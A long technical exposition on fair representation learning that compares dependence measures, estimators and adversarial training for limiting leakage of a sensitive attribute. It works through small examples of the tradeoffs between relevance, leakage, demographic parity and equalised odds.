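|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best t | 0 | 0.62 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.95 | 5.0 | none |

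The scale stays at 1 only if weighted relevance and weighted leakage cancel exactly. If leakage outweighs relevance by enough, shrinking the representation to a constant is optimal.

Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.001 in their simulations and on *Adult*, so g only has to exceed 0.0016. Useful representations easily exceed this threshold. For example, if Y indicates whether the first of the 8 components is positive, the relevance is about 0.08. With α = 0.5 and no leakage, g is about 0.04, or 25 times the threshold. To keep t within 10% of 1, λ would have to be about 0.2.

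Something other than the energy term must therefore fix the scale. The theory of Zhou and colleagues assumes a network with bounded outputs, but their tables of training settings list quantities such as learning rates and numbers of passes, and no bound. Without a bound, the scale depends on when training stops.

A large scale does no harm by itself, because the later predictor can divide it out. But the results for standard normal representations no longer describe what the network is minimising, and a leakage value is hard to interpret without knowing the scale. Standardising R(X) before computing the distances would remove the problem.

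Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, limit the scale explicitly by clipping each component to the range from −10 to 10. They train the representation and a predictor together, minimising

cross-entropy + b·V[R(X),A] − c·V[R(X),Y],

where V is again distance covariance. They allow c to be zero, since cross-entropy already rewards information about Y. But the network can then lower the measured leakage by shrinking R(X), and the predictor can magnify it again at no cost in cross-entropy. Clipping prevents only growth, so something must also limit how steep the predictor can be. With c above zero, the loss instead rewards growth whenever c·V[R(X),Y] exceeds b·V[R(X),A], and the clipping then sets the scale.

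Shi and colleagues also extend the earlier bound for smooth scores to representations with several components. Shrinking the representation can't improve this bound, because dividing R(X) by 4 halves the square root of the leakage but doubles the factor that measures how sharply the score changes.

Shi and colleagues aim for equalised odds by measuring leakage separately within each value of Y and averaging the results. Their estimator compares people in groups of four with the same Y, so each value's weight is proportional to the fourth power of its frequency. If a quarter of the population has a high income, leakage among those people gets a weight of 1/82, or about 1.2%. They acknowledge that this makes the guarantee weak for rare values of Y.

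### What the convergence theorem promises

The second theorem of Zhou and colleagues concerns learning from n records. If R₀ is the best representation and R̂ is the one that minimises the loss on the sample, the expected excess loss, E[L(R̂) − L(R₀)], shrinks at the rate

n^(−β/(2β + p)).

In this formula, p is the number of inputs and β describes how smooth R₀ is. The theorem assumes bounded data and a network whose size grows with n in a prescribed way.

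In the simulations, n is 10,000 and p is 50. With β = 1, which roughly means that R₀ has limited slopes, the rate is 10,000^(−1/52), or about 0.84. Halving the rate from its value at n = 1 would take 2⁵² records, about 4.5 quadrillion. The rate is also multiplied by a constant, which is at least 15,000 in this setting if the components of R₀ reach values of 1 or more. The theorem therefore shows that the method eventually converges, but gives no useful guarantee at this sample size. A much smoother R₀ would improve the rate, to 0.1 with β = 25, but the constant would then be far larger.

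The scaling analysis shows that the choice of λ matters, although the proof sets α to 1/2 and λ to 1 "without loss of generality". With λ = 1, the energy term easily limits the scale in the example above, but with λ = 0.001 no minimiser R₀ exists unless the outputs are bounded.

The theorem also concerns only the loss. A loss close to its minimum doesn't make a representation nearly sufficient, although Huang and colleagues describe a similar result for their own method as "asymptotic sufficiency". With distance covariance, even an exact minimiser may be insufficient, as in the clock face example.

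Shi and colleagues treat the two questions separately, first bounding the excess loss at a rate like the one above. To conclude that R̂ approaches R₀, they also assume that the minimiser is unique up to rotations, reflections and shifts, and that the loss rises at some minimum speed as R moves away from it. If the loss rises quadratically, the error in the representation shrinks like the square root of the error in the loss, so a factor of 0.84 for the loss becomes 0.92 for the representation. Their R₀ is the best compromise for the chosen weights, so it needn't be sufficient or free of leakage. They also note that gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the minimiser.

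### An exact solution with kernels

Sadeghi and colleagues avoid gradient descent by using a simpler measure of dependence. Each component of their representation is a weighted sum of similarities between a new record and the training records. They define leakage as the sum of squared covariances between each component and a rich collection of functions of A, and relevance as the same sum with functions of Y. Unlike HSIC, this measure applies no further functions to the representation.

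The components must have variance 1 and be uncorrelated, apart from a small adjustment for numerical stability. This fixes the scale, and any representation of this type can meet the condition after a one-to-one transformation. The convex combination is then a quadratic function of the unknown weights under a quadratic constraint, so maximizing it is an eigenvalue problem that a computer can solve exactly. Each eigenvalue is the amount that its component adds to the objective. Components with negative eigenvalues would lower the objective, so the method also determines how many components to keep.

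In the invented population, the degree and hours columns are coded as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and the measure is the squared covariance with income or gender. A component x·degree + y·hours, with x² + y² = 1, has covariance 0.15(x + y) with income and 0.3y with gender. At α = 1 the best choice is x = y, which is the count on a different scale. At α = 0.5 the best choice is y = 0.236x, and the leakage, measured by the squared covariance with gender, drops from 0.045 to 0.005.

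But the true leakage rises. Unlike the count, which gives the two middle records the same value, the new component gives all four records different values. Anyone who has the component can therefore reconstruct the long-hours column and guess gender correctly 80% of the time, up from 65%. Under the variance measure, the leakage doubles from 0.045 to 0.09.

Sadeghi and colleagues justify their measure by assuming that a short representation of high-dimensional data is approximately normal, in which case zero covariance does imply independence. They acknowledge that without normality the measure detects only whether the average of R(X) varies with A. The assumption is more plausible for the image features and census records they use than for two yes-or-no columns, which are far from normal, but a user can't take it for granted.

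In return, the optimum is much easier to estimate. Sadeghi and colleagues show that the error in the estimated best objective value is at most proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, regardless of the number of inputs. For one component with values between −1 and 1, the main term of the bound is about 0.05 at 10,000 records, with 95% confidence. They also prove that, with α = 1 and a suitable kernel on Y, a linear predictor on the representation can reach the lowest possible squared error.

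### Penalising predictions instead

Many methods, including those that Baharlouei and Razaviyayn describe, penalise leakage of the sensitive variable through the prediction and don't constrain the representation. They use an ordinary prediction loss in place of the relevance term. A predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so it can't grow without bound.

Such a penalty protects only the prediction it applies to. Suppose a network's last hidden layer contains both columns of the invented population and its output uses only the degree. The penalty is zero, but anyone who reuses the hidden layer can guess gender as well as before. Monotonicity guarantees that a prediction computed from R(X) is no more dependent on gender than R(X) is, so low dependence in the prediction doesn't imply low dependence in R(X). Penalizing only the prediction may be enough for a bank that will only ever use one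 score, and it leaves the network more freedom.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, compare the distributions p and q of the predictions in two groups by

D(p,q) = −log[(∫pq)² / (∫p² ∫q²)].

D is zero exactly when p and q are the same. The estimate uses a Gaussian kernel to compute the average similarity between predictions within each group and across groups. D depends only on the angle between the two groups' mean embeddings. Maximum mean discrepancy, a common alternative, is the distance between them, so it also depends on their lengths. The full objective adds D and a penalty on large network weights to the cross-entropy. Comparing all pairs in a batch of B records takes on the order of B² operations, as it does for HSIC.

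Liu and colleagues argue for this measure partly because it is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence when both distributions are normal, which they call a "tighter bound". But a low value of a smaller measure need not ensure that selection rates are similar, whereas a low Kullback-Leibler divergence does, by Pinsker's inequality.

For example, suppose that half of the men and half of the women all receive the same score. The other men are spread evenly over 100 higher scores and the other women over 100 lower ones. If only equal scores count as similar, D is 2 log(1.01), or about 0.02, because squaring the probabilities gives the shared score nearly all the weight, whereas the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. A bank that selects everyone above the shared score accepts half of the men and none of the women. For that decision D is log 2, or about 0.69, so processing the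 score has raised D 35-fold and monotonicity fails. With a wide Gaussian kernel, nearby scores would count as similar and D would reflect more of the difference between the groups, but it would then depend on the kernel's width.

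## Estimating dependence from samples

Training estimates dependence from a batch of perhaps 128 records rather than from the whole population. The variance measure compares the proportion of men among people with the same R(X) to the overall proportion. If R(X) is continuous, no two records in the batch have the same value, so the proportion at each value comes from one person and is either 0 or 1. Calculating the measure directly from the batch therefore gives the highest possible leakage, whether or not R(X) is related to gender.

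Mutual information estimated from samples is also biased upward, though less severely, when representations have few values. If two independent fair coins are each tossed twice, there is a 1/4 probability that both land differently on the second toss. The sample then looks like perfect dependence, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise it is zero, so the estimate averages 0.25 bits even though the true value is zero. More tosses reduce this bias but never remove it.

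Bias matters because each gradient descent step estimates dependence from one batch. The errors cancel over many steps if the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches is the true value. Otherwise, training optimises a different quantity.

### Which measures have an exact estimator

In June 2026, Yuqing Kong showed in *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* how much requiring an unbiased estimator limits the choice of dependence measure. If U and W each take finitely many values, a measure has an unbiased estimator from d records exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most d in the joint probabilities P(u,w).

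An older result shows that a quantity has an unbiased estimate from d independent records exactly when it is a polynomial of degree at most d in the joint probabilities. The probability of drawing a particular sequence of d records is a product of d joint probabilities, so the expected value of anything computed from them is such a polynomial. Conversely, P(u,w)² is the probability that two records both have the values u and w, so checking whether they do gives an unbiased estimate of it. The same method works for any other product of joint probabilities, and a polynomial is a weighted sum of such products. Mutual information contains a logarithm and the variance measure divides by P(u), so neither is a polynomial, and neither has an unbiased estimate from a fixed number of records.

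Quadratic mutual information is one. It is the sum of (P(u,w) − P(u)P(w))² over all pairs of values, which is HSIC with kernels that are 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Four records are enough for an unbiased estimate:

- add 1 if records 1 and 2 match on both U and W;
- subtract 2 if records 1 and 2 match on U, and records 1 and 3 match on W;
- add 1 if records 1 and 2 match on U, and records 3 and 4 match on W.

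This measure is zero exactly at independence, but it can rise under processing. Kong gives an example that fits a group of 12 people, whose representation is one of three codes:

| Code | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 4 |
| c | 3 | 1 |

The quadratic mutual information between code and gender is 1/12. Merging codes a and c raises it to 1/9, even though this doesn't change the information about gender, since both codes are 75% men. A network can therefore reduce the measured leakage to 1/k of its value, without changing the true leakage, by splitting every code at random into k equally likely copies.

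The squared determinant has the opposite fault. When U and W have the same number n of values, their joint probabilities form a square table, and the square of its determinant is a polynomial of degree 2n, so 2n records are enough. Random processing of U multiplies the table by a matrix T whose columns are probability distributions. This multiplies the determinant by det T, which lies between −1 and 1, so processing can't increase the measure. But the determinant is also zero for some dependent variables, such as these, counted over 18 people:

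| | W = 1 | W = 2 | W = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| U = 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| U = 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row is the average of the other two, which makes the determinant zero. If U and W were independent, every cell would contain 2.

### The impossibility theorem

Kong proves that no polynomial avoids both faults in general. Let U have n possible values and W have m. Consider polynomial measures that are zero when U and W are independent and never increase under random processing of U that leaves n unchanged.

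- If n is larger than m, every such measure is zero for all distributions.
- If n equals m, the measure is the squared determinant times another polynomial. It therefore misses the same dependent tables, and unless it is zero everywhere it needs at least 2n records.
- If n is smaller than m, a nonzero measure also needs at least 2n records.

If processing can also change the number of values, only the zero measure remains, for any n and m. The first case covers leakage about a yes-or-no variable when the representation has three or more values.

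The proof requires only that the slopes of the measure V stay continuous up to tables with empty rows, as they do for every polynomial. Suppose code c is available but nobody has it. If we relabel a small random share of the people with code a as c, V doesn't change, because merging the two codes undoes the relabelling. If we then move a few men from a to c, or from c to a, merging still recovers the original table. Neither move can lower V, so its slope in this direction must be zero. By continuity, the slope is still zero when the share relabelled as c shrinks to nothing.

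The same argument works for code b and for women. Moving people directly from b to a therefore also has zero slope, so we can move everybody to code a without changing V. U is then constant, so V must have been zero originally. If processing may change the number of codes, we can add an unused code to any table without changing V, so V is zero for every table.

Mutual information avoids this problem because its slope jumps at the point where a code is empty. When a few men and no women start to use that code, mutual information rises at a rate that doesn't approach zero, however few men there are.

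The three requirements imply the data processing inequality, as shown earlier, so no measure that meets them for all variables has an unbiased estimator from a fixed number of records. There is an exception when U and W each have two values and processing keeps them two-valued. The squared determinant of their joint probability table is then zero only when they are independent, and four records are enough to estimate it without bias. For long hours and gender in the invented population, it is (0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1)², or 0.0225.

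The theorem also affects any loss computed separately on each batch. With batches of 128 records, the average of any such loss over batches is a polynomial of degree at most 128. Suppose A is binary and the representation takes at least three values. If the average loss obeyed the inequality, then by Kong's results it would depend only on how common each value of A is, and the network would have nothing to minimise.

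The theorem doesn't rule out estimators that are biased but consistent, meaning they approach the true value as the number of records grows. Calculating mutual information directly is one such method for variables with few values. A formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) implies that about 380,000 records are enough to estimate the information between a three-valued representation and gender to within 0.1 bits, with 95% confidence. This worst-case figure holds for every distribution. Kong leaves open how closely a smooth measure can approximate the inequality.

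### Lower bounds and their direction

For continuous representations, the usual approach is to train a second network that predicts W from U. Let q(w | u) be its predicted probabilities and H(W) the entropy of W. Then

I(U;W) ≥ H(W) + E[log q(W | U)].

The gap between the two sides is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions, so it is zero only when the two distributions match. The last term is the negative log loss, so ordinary classifier training raises a lower bound on relevance.

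Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, list several other lower bounds. MINE, a widely used estimator, trains a network T, known as a critic, to maximise

E[T(U,W)] − log E[exp T(U,W′)],

where W′ comes from a different, randomly chosen record. Apart from sampling error, this never exceeds the mutual information, however bad the critic is.

A lower bound is suitable for relevance. The encoder (the network that computes R) and the predictor are both trained to raise the bound, and if it reaches 0.14 bits, the relevance is at least 0.14 bits. For leakage, the encoder is trained to lower the bound while the predictor is trained to raise it. A low value can then mean that R(X) contains little information about A, or that the predictor is poor at extracting it. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) gives an extreme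 case. If X has 256 equally likely values and the representation is X itself, the representation leaks 8 bits, but a critic that always outputs zero gives an estimate of zero.

They also reanalysed experiments on language models split between a user's device and a remote server, which tested how much private text could be recovered from the numbers exchanged between the two. One set of experiments required 24 different attacks, of which 20 failed a calibration check, so any failure by these 20 to find a leak was not evidence of privacy. The four that passed still proved leaks in 13 of the 19 configurations, because a successful attack is valid evidence regardless of the other attacks' results.

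### One round of adversarial training

Adversarial training uses such a predictor of A, called the adversary, as its leakage term. *Scalable Infomin Learning* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes each round as follows. The program draws a new small batch of records and a new, separate subset, which is often larger. It holds the encoder fixed and trains the adversary on the subset for several gradient steps, which raises the estimated leakage. Then it holds the adversary fixed and updates the encoder with one gradient step on the batch to lower the prediction loss for Y plus β times the estimated leakage.

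Suppose that the encoder outputs the count in the invented population, which leaks 0.139 bits about gender. At counts of 2, 1 and 0, the true shares of men are 80%, 50% and 20%. An untrained adversary that predicts 50% for everybody gives an estimate of zero. After a few steps it might predict 60%, 50% and 40%, which raises the estimate to 0.073 bits. The estimate reaches the full 0.139 bits only when the adversary predicts the correct shares. If the adversary's training stops early, at 0.073 bits, the encoder is trained against an estimate that is about half of the true leakage.

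The encoder can also lower the estimate without removing any information. If it swapped the codes for counts of 2 and 0, an adversary fully trained on the old codes would be wrong about most of the people in those groups, and the estimate would fall to −0.461 bits. The true leakage would still be 0.139 bits, and the estimate would return to that value once the adversary was retrained in the next round. If the encoder keeps changing before the adversary has adapted, this cycle can continue indefinitely. More adversary steps per round help, but the total number of adversary steps is the number of encoder steps times the number of adversary steps for each.

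More training steps don't help an adversary that is too simple. In the earlier example where R(X) is 5 for every man and 0 or 10 for every woman, the best logistic regression on R(X) predicts 50% for everybody. The estimated leakage is zero, although R(X) reveals gender completely. The encoder also receives no signal to change, because the adversary's output doesn't depend on R(X).

The adversary's loss also affects which kinds of dependence it can detect. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game to make the components of a representation independent. Small networks predict each component from the rest, and the encoder is trained to increase their squared error. It could do so by enlarging its outputs, so the method rescales every component to variance 1. The encoder then does best when the networks can only predict each component's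 average, but this doesn't guarantee independence. For points spread evenly around a circle centred at zero, the best squared-error prediction of either coordinate from the other is always zero, yet each coordinate determines the other's absolute value. Information about a numerical sensitive variable, such as age, could remain in a representation in the same way. This problem doesn't arise when A is a yes-or-no variable, because its average determines its whole distribution.

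Estimates on the training data can also be too low because the networks have overfitted. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore set some records aside, train a new adversary once the encoder is finished, and compare its predictions for the two groups on those records. A confidence interval gives an upper limit on the difference. With 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman, Hoeffding's inequality, one of the options they mention, puts the 95% limit 8.6 percentage points above the observed difference. This limit applies to the adversary they trained. To extend it to every later user, they assume that the adversary is optimal, though they acknowledge that in practice it is only an approximation.

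### Upper bounds

Cheng and colleagues proposed their measure, CLUB, to replace the lower bound with an upper one:

CLUB = E[log p(W | U)] − E[log p(W′ | U)].

Here p is the true conditional probability, and W′ again comes from another record chosen at random. CLUB exceeds the mutual information by E[log p(W′) − log p(W′ | U)]. This difference can't be negative, because for each value w the average of p(w | U) over U is p(w), and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. For the count and gender, CLUB is 0.3 bits, about twice the true leakage.

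In practice nobody knows p, so a network q has to approximate it, and the guarantee disappears. These are the values for the count, whose true leakage is 0.139 bits:

| Predicted share of men at counts 2, 1 and 0 | Lower bound (bits) | CLUB with this predictor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60%, 50%, 40% | 0.073 | 0.088 |
| 80%, 50%, 20% (correct) | 0.139 | 0.300 |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 0.107 | 0.475 |
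| 20%, 50%, 80% (reversed) | −0.461 | −0.300 |

With symmetric predictions like these, the learned version is an upper bound only if the predictor assigns a probability of at least about 66% to being a man in the group that is 80% men. Below that, it underestimates the leakage, as the adversary does.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the learned version remains an upper bound if q is closer to the true joint distribution than to the distribution in which U and W are independent. Otherwise, its error is smaller than the error of q, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. But that divergence equals the gap between the true leakage and the lower bound, so nobody can calculate it without already knowing the leakage.

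*Variational Secret Common Randomness Extraction* (2025) computes both bounds with the same predictor and proves that the lower one never exceeds the upper one. It also proves that the learned upper bound is zero for every predictor when the variables are independent. A nonzero value therefore indicates dependence, but the bound can also be zero when the variables are dependent, as the first row of the table shows.

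Later work doesn't always make this distinction. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) states that the bound holds for any q, but the first row is also a counterexample to that claim. *LEGO* (2025), which uses CLUB to remove personal attributes from recommender systems, correctly notes that the learned version has no such guarantee.

*Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) attributes MINE's high variance and instability to its exponential term. CLUB lacks this term, which gives it a practical advantage. But *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on glaucoma detection, found its own proxy for mutual information more effective and stable than CLUB at removing sensitive information.

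### What a sample can certify

Even with a perfect critic, the exponential in MINE causes a problem, because the average of exp T can depend almost entirely on events too rare to appear in the sample. An event with probability 1/N is absent from N records at least a quarter of the time. If T can be as large as F, such an event can contribute exp(F)/N to the average. MINE subtracts the logarithm of this average from the mean of T, which is at most F. A cautious estimate has to allow for the unseen event, so it can be at most F − (F − ln N) = ln N nats.

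McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a similar limit for every method. Suppose a procedure computes a lower bound on mutual information from N ≥ 50 records, and the bound is correct with probability 99% for every distribution. Then, with probability at least 96%, the bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, however large the true mutual information is. They also found an error in the original analysis of MINE, which had implied that far fewer records were enough for accurate estimates. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states a limit of ln n for lower bounds on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two distributions, given n draws from each.

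These limits don't matter for a yes-or-no variable, because its mutual information with anything is at most 0.69 nats, but they do matter for a variable with very many values. Identifying one person among a billion takes 20.7 nats, while the limit of McAllester and Stratos for 1,000 records is 18.8 nats. No method that works for every distribution could therefore reliably certify from 1,000 records that a representation identifies people completely.

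McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating H(W) and H(W | U) separately, using the log loss of a trained model for each, and subtracting the second from the first. The resulting estimate can be too high or too low, but it can reach large values. When A is binary, its entropy is easy to estimate, and this method is almost the same as the lower bound from an adversary.

For a continuous representation, no upper limit estimated from samples can certify that leakage is small without further assumptions. If the range of R(X) is divided into ten billion equally likely intervals, and a coin toss assigns each one to men or women, then R(X) determines gender. But among 10,000 records, the chance that any two fall in the same interval is only about 0.5%, and if none do, their genders look exactly like independent coin tosses. No method can reliably distinguish this representation from one with zero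 leakage. An upper limit that is valid for every distribution must therefore be close to 1 bit even when the true leakage is zero.

One solution is to round the representation to a few values before releasing it. Confidence intervals for finite-valued variables then apply, and rounding can't increase the leakage, by monotonicity. Another solution is to assume that the share of men changes smoothly with R(X), but training an encoder to defeat an adversary doesn't enforce this.

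### Sliced estimators

Another way to avoid estimating dependence in many dimensions is to first reduce each variable to a single number, a weighted sum of its components called a projection. *k-Sliced Mutual Information* (Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) defines sliced mutual information as the average mutual information between random projections of the two variables. The k-sliced version uses k projections of each variable at a time. Sliced mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent, and its estimation error depends much less on the number of dimensions than that of ordinary mutual information.

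Sliced mutual information violates the data processing inequality, and *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can distort training. If R(X) and Y each have ten independent standard normal components, and matching components have correlation 0.9, the mutual information is 8.3 nats. The sliced value is only 0.046, because two random projections are usually only weakly correlated. Even as the correlation approaches 1 and the mutual information grows without limit, the sliced value never exceeds 0.059. With more components, it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to their number.

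Replacing R(X) with ten copies of its first component lowers the mutual information to 0.83 nats but leaves the sliced value at 0.046, because a random projection of R(X) was already related to only one direction of Y. If Y also consists of ten copies of its first component, the sliced value rises to 0.83. Semenenko and colleagues call this a bias towards redundancy. In their experiments with self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, maximising sliced mutual information led to collapsed representations. Sliced mutual information has a different weakness as a leakage penalty, because adding components to R(X) that are unrelated to A lowers it.

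Chen and colleagues use slices to replace the adversary. Their program draws random projections of R(X) and A, squeezes each into the range from −1 to 1, and computes its powers up to the third. It then finds the weighted sums of these powers that correlate most strongly, which takes a single eigenvalue calculation instead of many gradient steps. Because the result is the strongest correlation found, it doesn't shrink as the number of dimensions grows, as an average does. But it is still a lower bound on maximal correlation, and it can miss patterns too complicated for cubic functions of the chosen projections.

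Max-sliced mutual information uses the best projections instead of random ones, and Tsur and colleagues find them with a neural network. Under smoothness assumptions, and leaving aside error from imperfect training, the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n if the network grows with the number of records n. Tsur and colleagues compared this measure with Chen and colleagues' method on data from 74,000 US census areas. The target was the share of children in poverty, and the sensitive variable was the share of women. Without a leakage penalty, the maximal correlation between the representation and the sensitive variable was 0.795. Chen and colleagues' method reduced it to 0.116. The max-sliced penalty reduced it to 0.220 with one projection and 0.026 with six, and the correlation with the target remained at 0.957. These correlations are also estimates from trained networks, so the true values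 may be higher.

Researchers have moved on from MINE but haven't settled on a replacement. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) tested several types of estimator on synthetic data and on images with known mutual information, and found that each type did best in some settings. Methods based on nearest neighbours need little computation but tend to fail in many dimensions. Estimators that train a critic work better on complex data but have trouble when the mutual information is large. A newer type uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data, and compares a model of the joint distribution with one in which the variables are independent. These estimators avoid the critics' limit at high mutual information but need more computation. They can also overestimate or underestimate mutual information,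 so they don't provide an upper bound on leakage either.

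## How much relevance must be given up

When the score P(Y = 1 | X) depends on A, no representation is both sufficient and free of leakage. Mutual information shows how large this conflict is, because its chain rule can be applied in either order.

### An identity and two limits

The information that a representation R contains about the pair (Y,A) splits in two ways:

I(R;Y,A) = I(R;A) + I(R;Y|A) = I(R;Y) + I(R;A|Y).

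I(R;Y|A) is what R adds about Y for someone who already knows A, and I(R;A|Y) is what R adds about A for someone who already knows Y. Rearranging gives

I(R;Y) = I(R;A) + I(R;Y|A) − I(R;A|Y).

The left side is the relevance and the first term on the right is the leakage. The last term can't be negative, and I(R;Y|A) is at most I(X;Y|A), because R is computed from X. Therefore

relevance ≤ leakage + I(X;Y|A).

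If R has zero leakage, its relevance is at most I(X;Y|A). If R is sufficient for Y, its relevance is I(X;Y), so its leakage is at least I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|A).

If Y depends on A only through X, this difference equals I(Y;A), the number of bits the target contains about A. Removing all leakage then means losing at least that many bits of relevance. In other cases the difference can be smaller or even negative, and when it is negative the two limits rule nothing out.

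### An example with two bits

Let A and B be independent fair bits, let X = (A, B), and let Y be 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. For example, A could record an applicant's group, B whether the applicant is qualified, and Y whether a company hired them, if the company hired every qualified applicant from group A = 1 and no one else.

Y is 1 a quarter of the time, and X determines it, so I(X;Y) is the entropy of Y, 0.811 bits. Y is certain when A is 0 and has one bit of entropy when A is 1, which happens half the time, so I(X;Y|A) is 0.5 bits. By the identity, a leak-free representation has a relevance of at most 0.5 bits, and a sufficient one leaks at least 0.311 bits.

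| Representation | Relevance I(R;Y) | Leakage I(R;A) | I(R;Y\|A) | I(R;A\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, both bits | 0.811 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.689 |
| Y | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R = Y is sufficient and leaks as little as a sufficient representation can. R = B leaks nothing but keeps only 0.311 bits of information about Y, well below the limit of 0.5 bits.

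Yet no leak-free representation does better than B. If R is independent of A, then A is 1 with probability 1/2 given any value of R. Y is 1 only when A is 1, so p = P(Y = 1 | R) never exceeds 1/2. A binary variable that is 1 with probability p ≤ 1/2 has at least 2p bits of entropy. Since p averages 1/4, at least 0.5 bits of uncertainty about Y remain once R is known, so R can contain at most 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information about Y.

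Zamani and colleagues give a general upper bound for zero leakage that also equals 0.311 here. For a yes-or-no target and two groups of equal size, it reduces to the entropy of Y minus the difference between the groups' base rates (the share of each group with Y = 1). The bound holds even if the program that computes R has direct access to Y and A.

### What noise in the target adds

In the invented population of 200 people, income contains 0.025 bits about gender. The identity therefore allows a leak-free representation to keep up to 0.123 of the 0.148 bits that the two columns contain about income. But the degree alone keeps 0.069, which is the most that any leak-free representation of these columns can keep. A leak-free R must be independent of long hours, so each value of R must describe equal numbers of people who do and don't work long hours. The best R groups the higher-scoring half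 of those who work long hours with the higher-scoring half of those who don't, as the degree does.

An encoder does better if it also receives gender as an input. It can then rank people by their score within their own gender, breaking ties at random, and output the rank. The rank is independent of gender by construction, but it keeps 0.101 bits of information about income, and the best predictions from it are correct for 134 people instead of 130. Leaving gender out of the encoder's input therefore makes it harder to produce a useful representation that is independent of gender.

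The limit on sufficient representations is even looser in this population. It says that they leak at least 0.025 bits, but the count, which leaks least among them, leaks 0.139. When A bears on Y only through X, a sufficient representation satisfies

I(R;A) = I(Y;A) + I(R;A|Y).

In the two-bit example, the last term was zero for R = Y. Here income is partly random, and the count describes both income and the circumstances behind it. Those circumstances carry 0.115 bits more information about gender than income does.

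### What a little leakage buys

In the two-bit example, a family of randomised representations R lies between Y and B. R is 1 when both bits are 1, and 0 when B is 0. When B is 1 but A is 0, R is 1 with probability k. R equals Y at k = 0 and B at k = 1.

With k = 0.9, the leakage is only 0.0018 bits, but the relevance is 0.026 bits higher than for B. With k = 0.5, the representation leaks 0.049 bits and keeps 0.467 bits of relevance. As in the earlier example with randomised counts, relevance grows faster than leakage near zero, so eliminating the last small amount of leakage removes a much larger amount of relevance.

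Zamani and colleagues study this problem with a limit ε on leakage and another limit on how much R may reveal about X. Their upper bound on relevance is H(Y|A) + ε, where H(Y|A) is the entropy of Y that remains once A is known. Because their encoder may use Y, the bound can be far above the relevance achievable from X alone. In the population of 200, the bound is at least 0.946 bits, although the columns contain only 0.148 bits of information about Y.

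They also construct representations, mainly using a lemma that, for any two variables, the second can be written as a function of the first and some variable independent of the first. In the two-bit example, Y is a function of A and the independent bit B. To use up the permitted leakage, the construction adds a randomised response, which sometimes reveals A and otherwise outputs a constant.

A simple version for the two bits outputs B and, with probability ε, A as well. It leaks ε bits and keeps 0.311 + ε/2 bits of relevance. At a leakage of 0.049 bits it keeps 0.336 bits, compared with 0.467 for the randomised family, so a convenient construction can be far from the best one. With a loose enough limit on what R reveals about X, they guarantee a relevance of at least H(Y|A) − H(A|Y) + ε. This equals the upper bound when Y determines A, but in the two-bit example it is negative when ε is below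 0.189.

### Parity and equalised odds pull apart

The last term of the identity, I(R;A|Y), measures how far R violates equalised odds, which requires R to be independent of A among people with the same Y. In the example, R = Y satisfies equalised odds but leaks 0.311 bits about A, while R = B satisfies parity but violates equalised odds by 0.189 bits. This violation occurs because, among people with Y = 0, those with B = 1 all have A = 0, so someone who knows Y can learn about A from B.

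*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) divides each of the two violations into non-negative parts. Both violations include the information about A that is unique to the prediction. The parity violation also includes redundant information, which can be obtained from either the prediction or Y alone. The equalised-odds violation also includes synergistic information, which appears only when the two are combined. For R = Y, all 0.311 bits of the parity violation are redundant. For R = B, the parity violation is zero, so the unique part is zero too and all 0.189 bits of the equalised-odds violation are synergistic.

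Parity and equalised odds can conflict completely. In one of their examples, an applicant's group A and qualification Y are independent fair bits, and a company hires an applicant exactly when A and Y match. Both groups have the same hiring rate, so parity holds, but the company hires only one group among qualified applicants and only the other among unqualified applicants. The equalised-odds violation is 1 bit, the largest possible. A perfect prediction of a target that agrees with A 90% of the time satisfies equalised odds but leaks 0.53 bits of information about A.

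Requiring both criteria at once is usually hopeless. Suppose Y is a yes-or-no variable with base rates b₀ and b₁ in the two groups. Under equalised odds, the distribution of R in group a is

P(R | Y = 0) + bₐ [P(R | Y = 1) − P(R | Y = 0)].

Suppose Y is binary and the representation R satisfies equalized odds, meaning that R is independent of the sensitive variable S given Y. The distribution of R in each group is then a mixture of P(R | Y=0) and P(R | Y=1), weighted by how common each value of Y is in that group. Demographic parity requires this mixture to be the same for both groups. If the base rates of Y differ, the mixtures match only when P(R | Y=0) = P(R | Y=1), which makes R independent of Y and therefore useless for predicting it. With three or more values of Y, some representations can satisfy both criteria and still be informative about Y.

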